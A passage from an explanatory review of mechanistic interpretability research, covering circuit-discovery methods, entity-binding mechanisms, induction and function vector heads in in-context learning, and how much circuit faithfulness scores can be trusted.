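These problems remain intractable even for shallow networks. Finding an approximately smallest circuit is also intractable, under all five definitions of approximation that were studied. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Counting the circuits that can produce an output is intractable too, so there is no efficient general way to find out how many alternatives a search has missed.

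ACDC runs in a reasonable time because it solves an easier problem. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is suited to finding a "quasi-minimal circuit", which reproduces the behaviour and has at least one part known to be essential. The other parts may be superfluous, so the circuit need not be the smallest.

These are worst-case results, so trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs apply to the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, not directly to searches over whole attention heads.

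They also identify a more manageable question relevant to backups, which is whether the output stays the same when a researcher removes any combination of neurons from a suspected set, up to a chosen number. This is intractable for large sets, but for small ones the researcher can try every combination. Ten neurons have only 1,024 combinations, although the researcher must first have some way of choosing the ten.

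## Different prompts, different mechanisms for the same task

Even a search algorithm that found every parallel path would return only one circuit for the whole data set. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, the choice of prompts determines which mechanisms the search can find. This happened with a task that researchers had mostly studied on very short lists.

### Entity binding by position

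To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect each person with a food and then look up the right person. Researchers call this entity binding. On the usual account, models do it by position. The model works out that "pie" is in the second pair, then retrieves the name from that pair. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this reliance on order, regardless of the words, as a common finding.

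Early evidence suggested that the account was incomplete. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that models mark each pair with a vector and have trouble telling nearby vectors apart, which may matter much more with twenty pairs than with three. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found positional information in a circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but could not characterise it precisely. Mentioning extra boxes before the right one interfered with it, and the meaning of the link between object and box also had an effect.

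Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found two more mechanisms. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the right group. If the question is what Ann loves, it retrieves the food from the group that contains "Ann". This works only if the answer comes after the question's word in the group, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can hold information about Tim, but not the reverse.

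To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can use the reflexive mechanism instead. It copies a pointer to "Tim" onto the token "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer, moves it to the last token and follows it back to "Tim".

### One patch, three answers

In a normal run, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that make the mechanisms lead to different answers. In their example, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

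They save the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt and patch it into the run on the first prompt. They do this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, where the stream holds the information needed to find the answer but not the answer itself.

| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | look in the second group | jam |
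| Lexical | look in Ann's group | ale |
| Reflexive | look for "pie" | pie |
| None (patch has no effect) | – | tea |

Four different answers require at least four groups, so no single test on two or three pairs could have separated all of these outcomes.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the patch might have copied the second prompt's answer. To test this, the researchers changed that answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the first prompt. Patching at the same layer no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, but patching one layer later did. So the stream held a pointer at the earlier layer, and that pointer had nothing to refer to in a prompt without "cod".

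In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers for groups in the middle. Some of the other answers matched none of the three mechanisms, but most of these were close to the position indicated by the patch, so the positional signal there is imprecise rather than absent. Where the positional mechanism was weak, the model relied on the other two. It mainly used the reflexive one when the question asked for the first item in a group, the lexical one when it asked for the last, and both when it asked for the middle item of three.

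The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two of the models on all ten tasks they designed, and the other seven on two tasks. They also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 groups in two models, and found that the positional mechanism became less effective in the middle of the list as the list grew.

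A list of two pairs has no middle, so it tests the positional mechanism only at the ends, where it works best. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses such lists. It replaces the average internal vector for questions about the first pair with the average for the second and checks whether the answer flips. Averaging over many names also removes whatever is specific to one name, including most of what a lexical signal or a pointer would carry. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) is more cautious, noting that its circuit may omit backup components and needs testing on larger sets of entities.

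### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote a simple formula for how the mechanisms combine. Let P, L and R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to after a patch. The score of group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R]

N is a bell curve centred on P, with a width σ that depends on P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A softmax over the groups turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to patched runs of Gemma 2 2B on one task and tested the formula on held-out combinations of P, L and R.

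The paper's headline figure of 95% agreement measures how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The table averages the scores over the three places in a group where the answer can appear.

| Version of the formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
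| Bell curve alone | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms alone | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |

The gap between 0.44 and 0.95 overstates how much the new mechanisms add. A model that uses only exact position scores worse than one that gives every group equal probability, because it puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit for near misses. Spreading that probability over nearby positions raises the score to 0.76, and the other two mechanisms still add a good deal more.

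These figures describe conflicts that the researchers created between the mechanisms. When the positional mechanism was made to agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer the two shared. A share of 20% in the middle therefore doesn't mean that the model gets 80% of those questions wrong, or that position contributes only a fifth of the answer in a normal run.

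The balance also changes with text length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened. The positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models overlook information in the middle of long texts.

Training can also change which mechanism a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text describing up to eight coloured shapes. It answered questions about such lists perfectly, and the same kind of patch showed that it relied almost entirely on position. On longer lists, its accuracy fell to 37.2%. They then trained it further on images, where a shape's location is unrelated to the answer, and then on a mix of images and text. The resulting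 model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism and scored 69.5% on the longer lists. Three generations of Qwen language models used both mechanisms, with the lexical one 1.2 to 1.8 times as influential as the positional one.

### How averaging produces a single circuit

It took long lists and a specially designed patch to separate the binding mechanisms. Rai and colleagues explain why the usual search algorithms would not have done so. These give every edge e a score on each prompt x and then average:

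s(e) = (1/n) · Σᵢ s(e; xᵢ)

The circuit consists of the edges with the highest average scores. Suppose the model uses edge A on half the prompts and edge B on the other half, and each edge scores 1 on prompts where it is used and 0 elsewhere. Both edges average 0.5, so the search puts them into the same circuit, and the researcher doesn't notice that there are two mechanisms. If the model uses B on only 5% of the prompts, B averages 0.05. The search will probably leave it out, and the researcher then misses that mechanism.

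To test this, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks that a model would presumably solve in different ways. Half of the 600 prompts were sums such as "10 + 50 =", and the other half listed two objects in boxes and asked what one box contained. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on each task separately.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on binding |
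|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit does worse on binding than no circuit at all, yet the mixed circuit does well on both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly the two single-task circuits combined, which its faithfulness does not reveal. It has room for both because it contains 5% of the model's edges, or roughly 50,000.

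Mixing doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment with plain EAP, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on binding, so it largely kept one task and lost the other. The merging appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tried with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with EAP.

### The transfer test

Nobody studies arithmetic and binding as one task, but the same thing could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues looked for this with a transfer test, which checks whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants change the wording, the number of items, the kind of label or the position of the item in question, but not the task itself. For variants i and j, with circuits Cᵢ and Cⱼ and test prompts Dⱼ, the shortfall is

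shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f is faithfulness. The comparison is with the circuit found on variant j, so a variant on which every circuit scores badly doesn't count against circuit i. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeatedly drew two random samples from a variant's test prompts and recorded how far the same circuit's scores differed. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of these differences, which was typically 5.6 percentage points.

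| Task | Both directions work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, and many of those pairs share a variant, so the totals mostly describe binding. The three variants of sequence completion differ in the length of the pattern the model has to match. In contrast to binding, the circuit found on each of these variants also worked on the other two in every model.

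In seven cases, two circuits each failed on the other's prompts, which Rai and colleagues treat as their best evidence for different mechanisms. This happened in all three models with the IOI circuits for ordinary names and for labels such as "Person X". The fourth IOI case, in Llama, involved the circuits for prompts with three people and for prompts with an extra sentence about the indirect object.

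All three binding failures involved the last of eight positions. Two, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were between the last position and a middle one, which fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models rely on position mainly at the ends of a list. The third, in Llama, was between the last position and the first, where that account would predict more similar circuits. Some of the failures were also narrow. In one direction, the shortfall was 5.9 points against a limit of 5.3.

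### What a one-way failure shows

One-way failures are much more common and harder to interpret. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. But the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, where the first box's own circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be different mechanisms that overlap.

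The search may also have found a poor circuit for one of the variants. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for prompts that mention the indirect object first scored 0.52 on prompts with the other name order, where that order's own circuit scored 0.85. This counts as a failure. But the first circuit did only slightly better on its own prompts, scoring 0.59, so the failure could mean that it omits a lot of what the model does on both kinds of prompt.

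The noise limit doesn't fully rule this out, because it resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed. Running the search on different prompts of the same kind can change the circuit considerably. When Rai and colleagues ran it on two halves of the same variant's data, the circuits shared only 58% of their combined edges. The median overlap was 45% for pairs that failed in both directions, 55% for pairs that failed in one direction, and 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, so edge overlap hardly distinguishes the last two outcomes. Circuits with clearly different edges may also perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed only how common the input tokens were, and still found circuits with different structures that did the same thing.

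The test also counts only shortfalls as failures. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit found on lists of two scored 1.11. The eight-box circuit therefore passes, although its preference for the right answer is far stronger than the full model's. It would fail badly on a measure of how closely a circuit matches the full model.

A one-way failure therefore shows that a circuit found on one set of prompts doesn't adequately explain the model's behaviour on the other set, so it shouldn't be called the circuit for the whole task. Further experiments on what the components do are needed to show that the model uses a different mechanism.

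### When a transfer succeeds for the wrong reason

High scores can also mislead. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 26-head IOI circuit on prompts that mention "John" twice and "Mary" two or three times. The circuit did better than the full model, even though an algorithm that drops repeated names should fail on these prompts.

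| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. The circuit's logit difference exceeds the model's because of the ablation. Wang and colleagues found the circuit on prompts in which only "John" repeats, so it has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary". Ablating the path from "Mary" leaves "John" as the only repeated name these heads can detect. In the full model both paths work, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two names.

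Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the repeated "Mary" tokens. This added 10 edges to the original 110 for the prompts with two mentions and 20 for those with three. Faithfulness became 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. A new path patching search on these prompts found the same heads. GPT-2 small does seem to reuse the whole circuit here, but the earlier scores of 1.29 and 2.59 were not evidence of that.

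The model also did better on these prompts when "Mary" came before "John". Nainani and colleagues traced this partly to previous token head 2.2, which mostly responds to whichever name comes first. They did not explain the rest of how the model chooses between two repeated names.

### Sorting the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which divides a data set into groups before looking for circuits, so that each search averages only over prompts that the model handles alike. In the version they tested, they scored every edge on each prompt and kept the highest-scoring edges that together made up 99% of the total score. They compressed each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers and grouped the prompts with a standard clustering algorithm. An ordinary circuit search then found one circuit for each cluster.

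This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from a single task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, it produced four clusters of IOI prompts and three of repeated sequences. The circuits from the sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequences and scored close to zero on almost all IOI prompts, and those from the IOI clusters did the reverse. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

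Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, all of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. But the circuits from these clusters divided clearly by variant in only four of the seven cases, and less clearly in a fifth. In two cases, random groups also showed a division. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

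The clusters for entity binding are more informative than these totals. On lists of eight boxes, one of Llama's clusters contained only questions about the first position and another contained mostly questions about the last, while questions about the middle positions were mixed together. Qwen's clusters were similar. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same contrast between the ends and the middle by patching, and the clustering method found it without being given the position each prompt asked about.

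Rai and colleagues call the clusters hypotheses about mechanisms. The method assumes that edge scores reflect how the model computes its answer, and the result depends on several choices in the clustering, most importantly the number of clusters. Within tasks, the automatic rule typically produced ten clusters where there were only two or three variants, so the researchers set the number to match the variants. A researcher with a new data set wouldn't know how many variants it contains. Someone also has to work out what the prompts in a cluster have in common, and some clusters may have no simple description.

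### One circuit per prompt

Franco and colleagues avoid averaging altogether by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method looks for what causes an attention head to attend where it does. Before the softmax, the match between a later token d and an earlier token s is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix made from the head's query and key weights. Ω can be split into pairs of directions, each of which acts as a separate channel. The score is then a sum of what each component contributes through each channel. Franco and colleagues remove the most important contributions one at a time until the head's attention to s falls below a threshold. The contributions they had to remove become the edges of the circuit, and they repeat the process for the attention heads that produced them.

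The method takes one run of the model per prompt and needs no corrupted prompts. The researchers applied it to 3,000 IOI prompts, which covered 15 wordings in both name orders, and kept the prompts that the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by how many edges and channels they shared.

Circuits split by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M, while neither property explained the groups well in Gemma-2 2B. A researcher who varied only the order of the names would find the main division in GPT-2 small but miss the one in Pythia. Rai and colleagues' results partly agree. Their clusters also split roughly by name order in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen and Llama, prompts with either name order shared a cluster and most passive sentences fell into another.

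The groups were generally clearer when the comparison included edges and channels than when it only listed heads and MLP blocks. For example, a list of heads would not show that name mover 9.9's input differs depending on whether the right name comes first or second. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, it can't be the second item, and the signals have vaguer descriptions about repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from examples, so Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. Their method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal.

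They interpret the two groups as different mechanisms for identifying the name. But the signals that head 9.9 receives at the last token point in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders, which would also be expected if a single mechanism signalled which of two positions to avoid. Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition signals, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, supports this simpler explanation. Inverting the position signal while leaving the name signal intact gives −1.32, so the same heads then favour "John". However, the signals that head 9.9 receives at the name itself were close to unrelated in the two groups, which a simple reversal would not explain.

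## Credit given to the wrong mechanism: in-context learning

Researchers can also find a real mechanism and credit it with behaviour that another mechanism produces. The risk is greatest when the two mechanisms have similar components, because an experiment meant to remove one mechanism's components then removes some of the other's too. This happened with in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. For several years, induction heads were the leading explanation for this ability.

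### The 2022 case for induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier, then at the next "Harry" the head attends to "Potter" and raises its logit. As in the IOI circuit, an induction head relies on a previous token head to find the right place. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which rules out phrases the model has memorised. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

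Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, and the size of the improvement indicates how much the model gains from the extra context. Later papers write the measure as

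token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L is the average loss at that position. The more common measure is accuracy on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples and then a new question. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected the two measures to agree on average, but acknowledged that theirs does not isolate specific behaviours.

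Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and the loss-based measure of in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and they warned that something else could explain the correlation.

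### Function vector heads

An alternative came from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, who looked for heads by their effect on few-shot answers. One of their tasks was to give the opposite of a word. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated any task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer y:

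score(head) = P(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

They averaged this over prompts and tasks. They then took the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads and added up their average outputs on a task. The sum is the function vector for that task, and the ten heads are called function vector heads.

Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J made the model perform the task with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% on questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55% of the time, up from 1.5%. Copying can't explain these results, because the answer is not in the prompt.

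Todd and colleagues noticed that function vector heads resemble induction heads. These heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, which looks like prefix matching, although not all of them do this on other text with repeated tokens.

### Removing one kind and sparing the other

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of attention a head places on the token that induction would pick, measured on a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a repeat. The function vector score follows Todd and colleagues. They treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function vector heads, respectively.

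Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20 heads, while the 90th to 95th percentile covers ranks of roughly 50 to 100. Removing the 20 heads with the highest induction scores would spare most of the function vector heads, but removing 100 would take out many of them.

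Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated 1 to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, none of which they had used to score the heads. Removing the heads with the highest function vector scores reduced accuracy more than removing those with the highest induction scores, which reduced it more than removing random heads. The effects of the first two ablations converged as more heads were removed, as the heads' ranks on the two scores would suggest.

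They then repeated the experiment using "ablation with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and when removing function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it badly. Most of the damage previously attributed to induction heads therefore came from heads that also scored highly for function vectors.

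This casts doubt on earlier ablations that lacked such a control. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the top 1% and 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B by induction score. On tasks that the intact model solved almost perfectly, performance fell by up to 18.3%, much more than when they removed random heads. Some of the heads with high induction scores may also have been function vector heads. But the tasks involved recognising abstract patterns, so Yin and Steinhardt's results don't settle how much of the drop was due to induction.

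The comparison also somewhat favours function vector heads, because they are selected for raising the probability of the right answer on few-shot tasks, whereas induction heads are selected for where they attend in random text. This makes it less surprising that function vector heads matter more on few-shot tasks. Testing on new tasks shows that their effect carries over, but doesn't remove this advantage.

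### Why the loss measure gives the opposite result

Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite when they used the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function vector heads did. They think the choice of measure explains most of the conflict with earlier work.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three new models built to a 3-billion-parameter design, and their results help explain it. They removed 9% of the heads and recorded the loss at each position. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by similar amounts early and late in the text. Removing induction heads had a smaller effect at first, but the effect grew with position. Taking the difference between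 early and late loss therefore cancels much of the effect of function vector heads, just as a logit difference can cancel the effect of a relation head. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Function vector heads | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Induction heads | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

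Here the function vector heads matter more at both positions, but only the induction heads affect the measure. Similarly, in the conventionally trained model of the three, the function vector heads mattered more even for late tokens, but the induction heads ranked higher by the difference between early and late loss.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the measure by changing how a model learns. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one, they used a method called HAPAX, which left out the loss on every token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair. This affected 31.7% of the tokens and removed most of the incentive to learn induction. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Leaving out the loss on the same number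 of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps.

The HAPAX model still learned few-shot tasks such as naming a country's capital. Over 34 tasks that call for new answers, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples also never included the right answer, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% against 15.1%. These scores are low, so they are weak evidence about harder tasks.

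The token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The phase that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore good evidence that models learn to copy, but it does not reliably show when they learn to generalise from examples.

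### Model size and training

Much of the early causal evidence for induction heads also came from small models. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The gap widened as models got larger, so a study of Pythia-70M alone would not have revealed this. When effects were measured by loss, neither kind of head mattered more than random heads in the smallest models, and the advantage of induction heads in the larger models shrank with size.

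How a model is built also affects how much its few-shot performance depends on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues compared a conventional model with one built by repeatedly duplicating layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. With the exclusion in place, removing a large share of the induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the latter two than in the conventional model. Function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three.

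Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had been function vector heads earlier in training.

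Yin and Steinhardt suggest that heads learn induction first and abandon it once they learn something more effective. They also consider that these heads may still do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They prefer the first explanation because removing function vector heads without high induction scores still hurts accuracy. But that test spared only the heads in the top 2% by induction score, and a typical function vector head ranks just below that. Anything such a head contributes by induction would count towards function vectors, so the second explanation remains open.

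The HAPAX model more directly tests whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and such heads did not form in a sudden phase. Function vector heads developed anyway and still mattered for few-shot tasks. A model therefore doesn't seem to need many strong induction heads before it develops function vector heads. HAPAX did not eliminate prefix matching, so weaker induction heads might still help.

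### Copying words instead of tokens

Copying itself involves more than one mechanism. Llama-2-7b splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and an ordinary induction head, or token induction head, would copy these one at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy the whole word as a unit.

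To find heads that carry whole words, the researchers wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens came before a word, followed by the same string and the word's first token. They saved a head's output at the last token of the repeated string and patched it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. If this made the word's second token more likely two tokens later, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token. They did this with 1,024 names and phrases in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Few heads ranked near the top on both tests, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated.

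Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which repeated the words in the first, translated them or changed them in some other way. The table shows the results of mean-ablating each kind of head in Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little change |
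| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Putting words in capitals | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | accuracy falls |

Copying English words works like an OR gate, because either route is enough. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and weaker for single-token words.

After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads, the models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to copy. Llama-2-7b changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. These are individual examples. The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that number produced paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether.

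Concept induction heads are also easy to confuse with function vector heads. In both Llama models, the same head ranked first on both scores, but patching between translation prompts showed that the two groups do different things. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b tended to give the Spanish prompt's word, but in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function vector heads between prompts changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Yin and Steinhardt controlled only for token induction, so they may have credited function vector heads with some concept copying.

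### Induction over roles and classes

Whether induction heads explain in-context learning also depends on what counts as induction. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B examples of a simple rule, such as "cat dog cat" and "sun tree sun", and then an incomplete one, "pen cup". On prompts with two examples made of random tokens, the model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

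Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of heads. Heads in early layers mark each token's role, for instance that the third token repeats the first. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the token with that role ("pen"). Across all the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated only weakly with the ordinary induction score (0.13) but strongly with the function vector score (0.82). They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same.

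On this view, a kind of induction produces function vectors. But the researchers computed the symbolic induction and function vector scores on the same two rules, and the ordinary induction score on repeated random tokens. This difference in test data probably explains some of the contrast between the correlations. Testing only two rules also leaves open whether the same heads do symbolic induction on other tasks.

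*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar mechanism for off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the examples is one too large. Certain heads pass on the operation "add 1", whereas an ordinary induction head would pass on a token. Each of these heads contributes a different part of the operation.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) partly defends the role of induction. It studies prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, middle-layer heads store each example sentence's class at its label. Later "reader" heads then match a new sentence's class to the stored ones and copy the corresponding label. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens.

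In Qwen3-4B, removing 20 readers lowered the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one by 0.74, which is roughly the model's entire normal preference for the right label. Removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. Researchers would not have found the readers by using the standard induction score. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 16 heads with the highest scores suppress some of the readers, and removing those heads raised the log-odds by about 1. Researchers who chose which heads to ablate by that score might conclude that induction hinders the task.

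Gao and Gao's account also includes something like a function vector. In Qwen3-4B, two heads write a signal for the new sentence's class, which the readers use to find matching labels. These heads carried 40% of the effect of switching to a sentence of the other class. Gao and Gao call this signal the same kind of object as a function vector, which would make the two rival mechanisms successive steps in one circuit. The likeness is loose, though, because a function vector is an average over many different questions. It describes the task in general and loses most of what is specific to one question, including its class.

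## What a faithful circuit leaves out: the model's errors

A circuit can also score well on average without reproducing the model's errors. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time and explain none of its errors. If that circuit's logit difference were 2 too high on every error and matched the model's on all other prompts, its average logit difference would exceed the model's 3.56 by less than 0.02.

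### Scores that depend on the ablation

Two studies from 2024 questioned how much a high faithfulness score means. The first, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders), retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages, and got a faithfulness score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, while using values from single prompts instead of averages tended to lower it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

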